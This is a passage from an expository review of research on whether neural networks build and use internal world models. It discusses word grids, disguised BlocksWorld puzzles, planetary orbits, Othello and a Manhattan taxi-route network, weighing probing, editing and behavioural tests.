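Suppose a two-by-two grid has "apple" and "brick" in the top row and "cloud" and "drum" below them, and their activations are (0, 0) for apple, (1, 0) for brick, (0, 1) for cloud and (1, 1) for drum. The four neighbouring pairs each have a squared distance of 1, and the two diagonal pairs each have a squared distance of 2. The neighbouring pairs account for 4 of the total of 8, so the energy is 0.5, and the distance correlation is 1. If brick and drum exchange activations, the neighbouring pairs account for 6 of the 8, so the energy rises to 0.75 and the correlation falls to −0.5. If all six pairs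 were equally far apart, the energy would be 4/6, or about 0.67.

In most of Lepori and colleagues' tests, the fit improved as the walk got longer, though in some it later got worse. Like a good probe score, a good fit doesn't show that the model uses the grid.

### From the walk to a question

To test whether models use what they represent, Lepori and colleagues first changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to add another word. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to start a reply and then name a word that could come next. Only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second.

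The activations fitted the grid about equally well in both versions, so a worse representation can't explain the difference. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 tokens didn't help. But it isn't clear that the models used the grid even when they succeeded. A model can find a valid neighbour of "apple" by copying a word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk, so the delay may have disrupted copying rather than use of the grid.

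The second task makes copying much less useful. After the walk, the prompt lists pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "two steps down", and the model must give the partner of a new word. The walk never jumps two squares at once, so the answer never appears right after that word. The models got about 40 percent right on the 16-word grid, their best result for this rule.

Even 40 percent is not far above what a model could get by guessing. Only eight words on that grid have another word two squares below them, and the prompt gives six of the eight pairs. Those six pairs and the new word use up 13 of the 16 words, so a model that avoids repeating any of them and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. For the easier rule "one step down", picking a random neighbour also gives 33 percent.

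The low scores could mean that the models didn't represent the grid, but the energy and distance measures count against that. The models could also have been unable to work out the rule from the examples. To test this, Lepori and colleagues wrote every word's coordinates into the prompt, and some models then scored over 75 percent on the 16-word grid. Those models could learn the rule, so the remaining explanation is that they represented the grid but didn't use it to answer the question.

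Lepori and colleagues found a direct sign of this when they measured the energy again where the same words reappeared in the example pairs. It was higher there than in the walk, and "apple" carried less information about its position on the grid when it appeared in the examples. Starting the prompt with three solved problems that used the same words and grid didn't raise the scores.

These controls make it most likely that the models failed to use the grid they represented, but some doubt remains. Written coordinates are easier to use than positions implied by distances between activations, so the comparison changes the difficulty as well as the source of the information. The averages may also fit the grid better than any single activation does, and the model has to work with single activations. Finally, Lepori and colleagues inferred that the grid was inert from the models' wrong answers.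 Their definition concerns the grid's causal role, which they did not test by editing the representations.

They also tested four reasoning models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini), which write out their working before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. The researchers counted this as correct without checking where the models placed each word. Outsiders can't read these models' activations, so it's unclear whether they failed to build a full map of the words or built one and failed to use it.

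### Solved examples from other worlds

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues found a prompt that improves the scores, which they describe in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They use the "two steps" rule with fruit names on five kinds of grid. Before the question, the prompt includes up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk, example pairs and answer. Unlike the words in Lepori and colleagues' version, which stayed in the same places, the fruits are in different places in every problem, so earlier problems give no information about where they are in the final one.

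In the main experiment, accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models and all five grids. It also rose for models from other families, and even when the solved problems used different kinds of grid from the final problem.

Adding solved problems to the prompt hardly improved the models' representation of the final grid. Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe to project each fruit's activation onto a few dimensions in which neighbours are close together, then used the distances to predict which fruits were neighbours. The probe did about equally well with and without solved problems, and the Dirichlet energy barely changed. But the models represented the grid along different directions in activation space when the prompt included solved problems. Probes trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them. The directions changed less and less as the number of solved problems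 grew.

With more solved problems, the activations of the fruits in the example pairs fitted the grid better, which had been missing in Lepori and colleagues' tests. The models also paid relatively more attention to the walk when answering.

To test whether the model uses the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it at every layer with up to 20 rounds of amnesic probing, which repeatedly removes what a probe can read. As a control, they made edits of the same size in random directions. The table shows how much each edit lowered the log probability of the right answer on the 16-word square grid. A drop of 0.1 means the probability falls by about a tenth.

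| Model | Map erased, no solved problems | Random edit, no solved problems | Map erased, 16 solved problems | Random edit, 16 solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

With solved problems in the prompt, erasing the map did more harm relative to a random edit in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the change was statistically significant in 12. The harm from random edits fell in all 15 combinations, while the harm from erasing the map rose in only eight, so much of the change came from the models becoming less sensitive to random edits. With 16 solved problems, erasing the map did more harm than a random edit in nine of the 15 combinations. I take this as evidence that the models use the map somewhat more when given solved problems, but the effect is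 small and inconsistent.

Matsutani and colleagues think much of the improvement in accuracy comes from simple elimination. Models learn from the solved problems that the answer is never a fruit that has already appeared in the example pairs. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. On the 16-word grids, though, when a model picked one of the three remaining fruits, it was right more often than the 33 percent expected from guessing, so elimination wasn't the whole explanation.

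More recent closed models give stronger behavioural evidence. Given 32 solved problems and with its reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80 percent of its answers right. Shuffling the walk clearly hurt its performance, so it must have used the order of the words without writing out any working.

These results suggest that the same model can leave a map unused after one prompt and make some use of it after another, although a probe finds the map equally well in both cases. This changes the conclusion of the earlier study, in which Lepori and colleagues described a general weakness in how models use what they learn from a prompt. The evidence still has a gap, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of the model with the best answers, and much of the improvement in the models they can inspect comes from elimination. Moving one fruit to another square within the represented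 map would be a better test than erasing the map, because a model that uses the map should then give a particular new answer.

### Block puzzles in disguise

Long written reasoning gives a model more time to adapt its representations. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using a planning puzzle called BlocksWorld. The player rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them one at a time. Disguised versions keep the rules but change the words. In one, the four actions are called "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". QwQ solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 percent of those with this wording.

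The researchers made 15 such wordings. To represent an action, they averaged QwQ's activations for its name at a given stage of the reasoning and subtracted the average over all the actions. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of the same action under different names became more alike. The representation of "attack" came to resemble those of the words for picking up a block in the other wordings. It also resembled the representation of picking up in ordinary puzzles.

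To test whether this helped QwQ solve the puzzles, Kharlapenko and colleagues took these later representations from solved puzzles and inserted them near the start of its reasoning on new ones. Each edited activation was two thirds the original and one third the later representation, rescaled to its original length. Some of the inserted vectors came from the same wording, and others were averages over all the wordings. The table gives the average change in accuracy over 14 wordings, in percentage points:

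| Layer | Same wording | Average over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 |

Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.36 points. The paper's headline result, a rise from 33 to 43 percent, is for one wording at its best layer. Three of the eight averages in the table were statistically significant: both averages at layer 20 and the average over wordings at layer 40. Their p-values were between 0.021 and 0.044, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons.

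Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested giving each action the wrong action's vector, for example by using the vector for stacking wherever the model mentioned picking up. If the gains came from a better understanding of each action, the swap should have hurt performance. It did in the middle layers, but from about layer 30 the wrong vectors helped roughly as much as the correct ones. The researchers suggest that the vectors share some component that is useful whichever action they represent.

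Two other experiments support the idea that the differences between actions matter. Replacing each action's activations with that action's average over wordings left QwQ more accurate than replacing them with another action's average. Subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. These effects are all in the expected direction, but none is large enough to explain QwQ's success.

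QwQ's base model, which had no training in long reasoning, developed similar representations when it read QwQ's written reasoning. But it solved none of the disguised puzzles on its own, so its adapted representations can't be enough to solve them. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the two models differ because QwQ writes enough text to develop these representations and then use them.

### From orbits to forces

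A network can also adapt to a new task through further training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used further training to test whether a network that predicts the movements of planets has learned Newton's laws. Kepler predicted orbits from their elliptical shape, and Newton later explained them through a force that also governs falling objects and tides. A network might predict orbits just as well without representing anything like that force.

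Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The simulations followed Newton's laws, but the transformer received only a list of positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small amount of data for a new task. Many rules can fit so few examples, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules over others. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's laws should need only a few examples to learn about forces.

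For our own solar system, the network received the correct force at 1 percent of the points along each orbit and predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases did well when it had the true masses, velocities and positions, so the examples contained enough information.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions in each of five samples. Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between the bodies:

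| Source | Strength of the force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Network, sample 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Network, sample 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Network, sample 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Network, sample 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Network, sample 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in every sample when given the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate rule of thumb for each sample. But if the predictions are mostly wrong, the program will find formulas that describe the errors, and those could differ between samples even if the network always worked the same way.

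Another objection is that the network couldn't have inferred the planets' masses. A light planet's orbit around a heavy star barely depends on the planet's mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the force can't be calculated from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues largely answered this objection by training a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and giving it two example values from each test system. The network still did poorly, and its formula for the force was $m_1/e^r$.

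### Kepler's network and Newton's network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure, starting with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each one its own token. The tokens don't indicate which intervals are neighbours, so a new network has to learn which positions are close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained network's token vectors for the coordinates, R² was only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate positions.

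They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added random noise to the input so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks predicted orbits well but still didn't represent the force accurately. The deciding factor was how much of the orbit they could see. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then roughly

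$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}_t$$

A network given only the last two positions needs something like $\mathbf{a}_t$ to predict the next one, while a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The probe results matched this expectation. With two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the shape of the ellipse. With a hundred, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network given more positions also made better long-range predictions.

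On this account, Vafa and colleagues' network failed partly because of how it received the data, and a transformer can learn a form of Newton's law under the right conditions. However, Liu and colleagues support both claims only with linear probes. They didn't change the represented force to see whether the planet's path would change accordingly. Many probing studies would also count an R² of 0.9 as a success, so each network represents the other's quantities fairly well. The simulated planets all orbited the same mass, so the network only had to relate force to position.

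Vafa and colleagues' transfer test can show that a network hasn't organised its knowledge around the state the researchers specified, but it can't show that the network has no internal model. A network that fits ellipses, for example, has a model of orbits, with states and a way to continue them. It fails when tested on forces because it models something else.

### Othello as a test of transfer

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello and to an agent moving along a line of up to five positions. They randomly labeled each state 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

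The ring world from earlier illustrates the scoring. One clockwise move leads to tile 1, and so do two clockwise moves followed by an anticlockwise one. A network that relies on the tile should give both lists of moves the same label, whatever the labels are. The first score measures how often a network does this. The second measures how often it distinguishes lists that lead to different tiles, since a network could get a perfect first score by always giving the label 0. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

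| Network | Line of five: same state | Line of five: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on Othello moves gave the transformer no advantage in these new tasks and made it worse at distinguishing boards. The LSTM, an older type of network, did much better on the line task. It carries a running state from one move to the next, so it is better suited than a transformer to updating a position.

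The Othello scores can be reconciled with the editing experiments, in which Othello-GPT used its representation of the board to find legal moves. A network can use the board for that purpose and still rely on something else when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks, whose original training had rewarded only legal next moves, tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

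The random labels may also make the networks look worse than they are. Two boards that differ in one disc get unrelated labels, but a network that represents each square separately, as Othello-GPT seems to, would naturally treat them as similar and score lower as a result. The other transfer tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs or which half of the board has more black ones, are fairer in this respect. Networks with better scores on the random labels also tended to do better on these tasks, so the scores do reflect something useful.

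### Familiar tasks with changed rules

An older approach keeps a familiar task but changes one of its rules, so that a memorised answer is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2024) calls such problems counterfactual tasks. In base 9 addition, for example, 27 + 35 is 63, because the digits carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has only memorised ordinary sums would answer 62, whereas one that can apply the carrying procedure could adapt it to base 9.

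The disguised block puzzles use the same idea with words, and they were hard for most models of 2024 and 2025. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 fell from 92 percent on ordinary puzzles to 18 percent on disguised ones, and Llama 3.3 70B from 40 to 2 percent. These figures are no guide to what current models can do, but the differences between disguises are still informative. QwQ's accuracy depended heavily on the wording, although the rules were the same each time:

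| Words for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Random strings of letters | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

If QwQ had built its model of the puzzle only from the stated rules, the choice of words should have made little difference. Its score was low when "release" meant "pick up" and "grasp" meant "put down", which suggests that the ordinary meanings interfered. But it did no better with "connect" and "disconnect", which fit stacking and unstacking quite well. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from using words that belong together, because the model is worse at overriding a whole familiar scene than a few unrelated meanings.

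A model can fail such a task for reasons unrelated to whether it understands the rules. QwQ typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised puzzle, and the researchers cut it off at about 24,500, so it may sometimes have reached the limit before finishing. Llama Nemotron, another reasoning model, often found the right plan but wrote it in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

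Success is also ambiguous. When the names were random strings, QwQ recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld, translated the names back and finished in about 2,000 tokens. It applied known structure to a problem that looked new, but this doesn't show that it could learn unfamiliar rules. GPT-6.1-Terra's success with the fruit grids is better evidence of that ability because each arrangement was new, but the solved problems had already demonstrated the kind of answer required.

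Changing a rule also tests only part of counterfactual reasoning. In base 9, a model can follow the new rule without keeping track of base 10. The Lyon case also requires it to leave unrelated facts alone and keep track of the real capital. The word grids would allow an exact test of this. After the walk, a researcher could ask what would be two steps below each word if two words in the top row were swapped. On the 16-word grid, two of the eight answers should change and six should stay the same, and a later question about the original grid should still get the original answer. The researcher could then swap the same two words in the model's activations, without mentioning a swap in the prompt, and check whether the same two answers change.

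## The Manhattan taxi model and its internal map

In 2024, researchers studied the output of a network trained on routes through Manhattan and judged that it had not recovered the street map. But in September 2026, another group examined the same network's activations and found an accurate map that the network uses.

### Directions as text

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started from records of real taxi rides. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections linked by 9,846 streets, and wrote each ride as a starting intersection, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end token. They trained networks only to predict the next token, without giving them coordinates or a list of which intersections are connected.

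The researchers made three training sets and trained a network on each. The first used the shortest route for each ride. The second used the shortest routes after random changes to the length of every street, to imitate traffic. The third used random walks through the streets that stopped at the stated destination. On new pairs of start and destination, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time, and the network trained on the first set found the true shortest route in 97 percent of cases.

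The networks' top-ranked moves were almost always legal, but Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why this is weak evidence of an internal map. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves they allow much later.

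### Two routes to the same corner

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. Suppose a taxi can reach the opposite corner of a square block by going "east, north" or "north, east". If the destination is also the same, the same continuations are legal after both routes. Suppose "north, west" is one of them, and the network gives each of these two moves a probability of at least 20 percent after the first route but gives west only 0.4 percent after the second. With a threshold of 1 percent, the network accepts the continuation after the first route and rejects it after the second, so it fails the *compression* test.

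In the real test, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route, then checked every move in them after the other route. The pair failed if any move fell below the threshold.

The *distinction* test uses routes that end in different states. Suppose two corners both have an exit north, but a taxi can turn west afterwards from only one of them. Their next legal moves are the same, and only "north, west" separates them. Let $S$ be all the continuations that are legal from the first corner and not the second, and $B$ the minimal ones, which stop at the first move that separates the corners. Let $S_m$ and $B_m$ be the corresponding sets for the network, based on what it accepts after each route. Then

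$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap S_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap S|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. The results were:

| Training routes | Current intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
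| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network separates different states almost perfectly but fails half the compression tests at a threshold of 1 percent. The size of this failure depends partly on the threshold. At 0.01 percent, the compression score rises to 0.79 and the network still separates states almost as well, while at 10 percent the compression score falls to 0.16. Vafa and colleagues correctly point out that no threshold gives a perfect result on all three measures.

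They ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on all three measures, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. Language models also did badly on a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them consistently only 21 percent of the time.

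### A map with impossible streets

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate 6,400 rides between randomly chosen intersections, and a program drew the map those rides implied. The program used real streets where it could. When a ride took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a street in that direction, choosing the end point that let the rest of the ride continue for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, the researchers took correct rides and corrupted randomly chosen moves at the network's error rate. The map from these rides looked much more like Manhattan.

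They also forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move it ranked lowest, always leaving some route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid rides:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
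| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The study became a standard example of competence without understanding. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that a model could give near-perfect directions in New York without an accurate internal map. Quanta Magazine argued that a network with a consistent street map could easily have rerouted when researchers blocked 1 percent of the streets. But the networks whose performance collapsed at 1 percent were trained on shortest routes. The random-walk network, whose tangled map is the paper's main illustration, coped with far more frequent detours.

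The reconstructed map is also limited as evidence because it can contain false streets even when the underlying map is correct. A driver with a perfect street map who is wrong about which corner she has reached will try to take turns that don't exist there, and the program will record each one as a false street. The control with random errors doesn't rule this out, because her errors are systematic: she attempts turns that exist at another corner.

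### An accurate map inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues examined the same random-walk network, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations from rides passing through it and subtracting the average over all intersections. Using these directions at layer 18, they identified 99.6 percent of intersections at least nine times out of ten on new rides. The 2024 probe had already read the taxi's position with 99 percent accuracy, so this result alone would not have changed the verdict, but their edits provided new evidence.

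In the "teleportation" test, the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its goal. Another intersection, T, is also one move from the goal, but a taxi there would have to move in a different direction. The researchers changed the activation at layer 11 from X to T:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

Here $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the directions for the two intersections. The edit succeeds if the network's top choice becomes the move that leads from T to the goal. It succeeded in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent when the researchers used random intersections and 0 percent without an edit. They had chosen the strength of the edit using the same 200 cases, which could inflate the success rate, but the result also held across the full set of 24,877 suitable cases. For 94 percent of the intersections tested, the edit worked more than half the time.

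For the edit to have succeeded, the network must have combined the new position with the destination. Just making the exits of T more likely would not have been enough, because intersections have about two exits on average, and picking one at random would lead to the goal only about half the time.

A test of individual streets comes closer to testing the transition rule. The researchers replaced most of the network's activations for a very short ride with averages, so that no particular route could influence the result. They then inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first in 76.6 percent of cases, as noted earlier, and in the top five in 93.3 percent.

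A failure on this test doesn't mean that a street is missing. As a smaller network trained, its top-five score fell from 59 to 32 percent, while a probe for the next intersection became more accurate. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial set-up doesn't suit some networks, because it supplies only one earlier position and a network may normally rely on several. In the large network, the same kind of probe was 89.2 percent accurate at intersections that were not in its training data.

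### Map, position and direction

Beckmann and colleagues distinguish three abilities in the network: having a map, locating the taxi on it, and navigating towards the destination. The same distinction applies to a tourist, who can have an accurate map and still be lost, or know where she is and walk the wrong way.

The network locates the taxi mostly from the positions it has computed for recent moves. On rides of about 30 moves, the researchers erased the position information from all earlier moves, and their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. When they left the last six positions in place, accuracy was 91.7 percent. Erasing the information about which moves the taxi had made had almost no effect. The network therefore resembles the updating network in the ring world more than the one that recomputes the tile from the full list of moves.

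For navigation, the network uses what the researchers call a goal compass. This is a circle in a two-dimensional part of activation space, and the angle around it represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel that way, with a median error of 18 degrees after up to 12 moves. Removing it had a more revealing effect:

| Shortest distance to the goal | Rides that reach it | The same, without the compass |
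|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% |

Without the compass, the taxi still kept to real streets, with at least 99.5 percent of its moves legal, but it seldom reached distant goals. Removing a random plane of the same size had almost no effect. A test of legal moves would have missed the damage, and the map would have looked faulty if only arrivals had been tested.

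The abilities also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks and tested it during training. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the network represented the exact set of legal moves for 87 percent of intersections, and its compass was off by only 25 degrees. But the researchers could reliably read the taxi's position from the network at just 9 percent of intersections.

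### How a taxi gets lost

The network represents each of more than 4,500 intersections as a direction in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 90 percent of the variation between these directions lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap heavily. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour, whereas unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart.

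This superposition does little harm as long as the position signal is strong. Suppose the true corner's signal has a strength of 500, and another corner's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true corner's. The overlap alone gives the wrong corner a reading of 300, so noise would have to add more than 200 for it to read higher than the true corner. If the signal drops to 200, the wrong corner reads 120, and noise has to add only a little more than 80.

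The signal becomes weak on long rides that are still far from their goal. Such rides were rare in training, because a typical random walk ended only nine moves from its start by the shortest route. The rides used to reconstruct the map had a median distance of 32 moves. States in which the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go account for 0.1 percent of ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of the test rides, and 57 percent of the illegal moves in the test occur in them.

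The network tends to represent intersections that have the same legal exits with similar directions, which gives it some protection against these errors. If it confuses two such intersections, its next move will still be legal at the true one. It can then use the recent positions to correct the mistake, and it corrected about two thirds of errors within five moves. When the signal is weaker still, the network also confuses intersections with different exits, and the taxi tries to turn where there is no street.

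Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by what the activations showed just before them:

| State of the position signal | Share of illegal moves |
|---|---|
| A wrong corner with a similar direction is strongest | 25% |
| The right corner is strongest, but others still promote their own exits | 24% |
| The signal is so weak that an almost unrelated corner is strongest | 29% |
| A pattern that promotes stopping is active, with unusually high noise | 16% |

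In every group, removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of an illegal move by at least 63 percent. In rides where the network had located the taxi correctly, weakening the signal and adding noise could also produce illegal moves.

The same problem accounts for much of the poor compression score. In each of 146 pairs of routes, the activations correctly identified the corner where both routes ended, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The researchers then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away, although the activations for the distant destinations still identified the shared corner in almost every case.

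The scoring rule magnifies this effect. For the farthest goals, the 30 continuations contain about 2,500 moves, all of which must clear the threshold. If each move had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling short, only about 8 percent of pairs would pass. A low score therefore shows that the network goes wrong somewhere on a long ride, but it doesn't show that the network fails to recognise the corner.

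This matters beyond the one network because other researchers have adopted the benchmark. For example, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses it to judge the coherence of world models from different training methods. An improvement in compression could come from a better map or just from keeping better track of the taxi.

### Supplying the correct position

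If the network had a false map, it would still output moves along streets that don't exist even when given the taxi's exact location. Beckmann and colleagues supplied that location by adding the direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Before | With the position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
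| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair eliminated about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, which is strong evidence that the map was sound and the taxi's position on it was the problem. It eliminated only about a quarter of the detour failures. In some of those failures, the taxi stopped at the wrong place without breaking any rule, which a stronger position signal may not prevent. The researchers also had to keep track of the taxi for the repair to work, so the network's own ability to do so did not improve.

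Training can improve that ability. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. One of these networks also learned to predict its own next activation from the current one and the next move, which trains it to keep a compact record of the taxi's state. Beckmann and colleagues found that the large network lost the taxi's position on 1.52 percent of steps in the long test rides, compared with 0.56 percent for the ordinary small network and 0.24 percent for the one that also predicted its activations. The small networks completed about 78 percent of the detour rides, but their maps were no better than the large network's on most measures.

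Teoh and colleagues also criticised the original test rides because some destinations were up to 100 moves away, so a network with a correct map could still fail by planning badly. They limited the distance to 50 moves, and their ordinary network scored 0.65 on compression. On the original rides, Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.52 for the same network.

### A compass without a good map

The networks trained on shortest routes show that the internal tests can also return a negative verdict:

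| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest, with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

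Both networks have a good sense of direction but a poor internal map of the streets. This fits their behaviour, since they find excellent routes in familiar conditions but fail almost immediately when a detour takes them off those routes. The type of route used in training is probably the main reason they differ from the random-walk network, but that network also had the largest training set, with 91 million rides compared with 31 million and 2.9 million for the others.

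The figures for identifying intersections seem to contradict the 2024 result, in which a probe identified the current intersection with 91 percent accuracy in the shortest-route network. The difference comes from the method used to read the intersection. In a separate test on that network, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the averaged directions. Although the probe was more accurate, editing along its directions moved the taxi in only 20.5 percent of cases, compared with 35.5 percent for the averaged directions.

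Even the random-walk network may not use all the geography it encodes. A linear function of its intersection directions predicts latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 in an untrained network. When plotted, these predictions look like a map of Manhattan, but Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses this layout. They base their case for a map that the network uses on the intersections, streets and compass.

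### What is left of the 2024 verdict

The random-walk network is still unreliable for giving directions, even though the error lies in the taxi's position and not in the map. It takes an illegal turn in 8.5 percent of the long test rides and fails more than a third of the hardest detours.

The original conclusion that the map is false no longer holds for the random-walk network. Its rides were consistent with either a false map or a network that had lost its place on a true one, and the edits and the repair favour the second explanation. The original conclusion still looks largely right for the networks trained on shortest routes.

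The original researchers' closest thing to a reply is their 2025 paper on planets and Othello, which came out before the new analysis. In it, Vafa and colleagues defend testing behaviour, arguing that the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not predict what a model does with new data. They also concede that testing a fixed model on one task, as they did in 2024, ignores that people use such models as a starting point for new tasks. The taxi network partly supports them, because someone who had seen only its accurate map would not have predicted its failures on long rides.

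Their other argument is weaker. They took networks' tendency to treat states with the same legal moves alike as a sign that the networks recover only enough of the state to choose a legal move. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves, but it still distinguishes nearly all of them, so this grouping is compatible with a detailed map.

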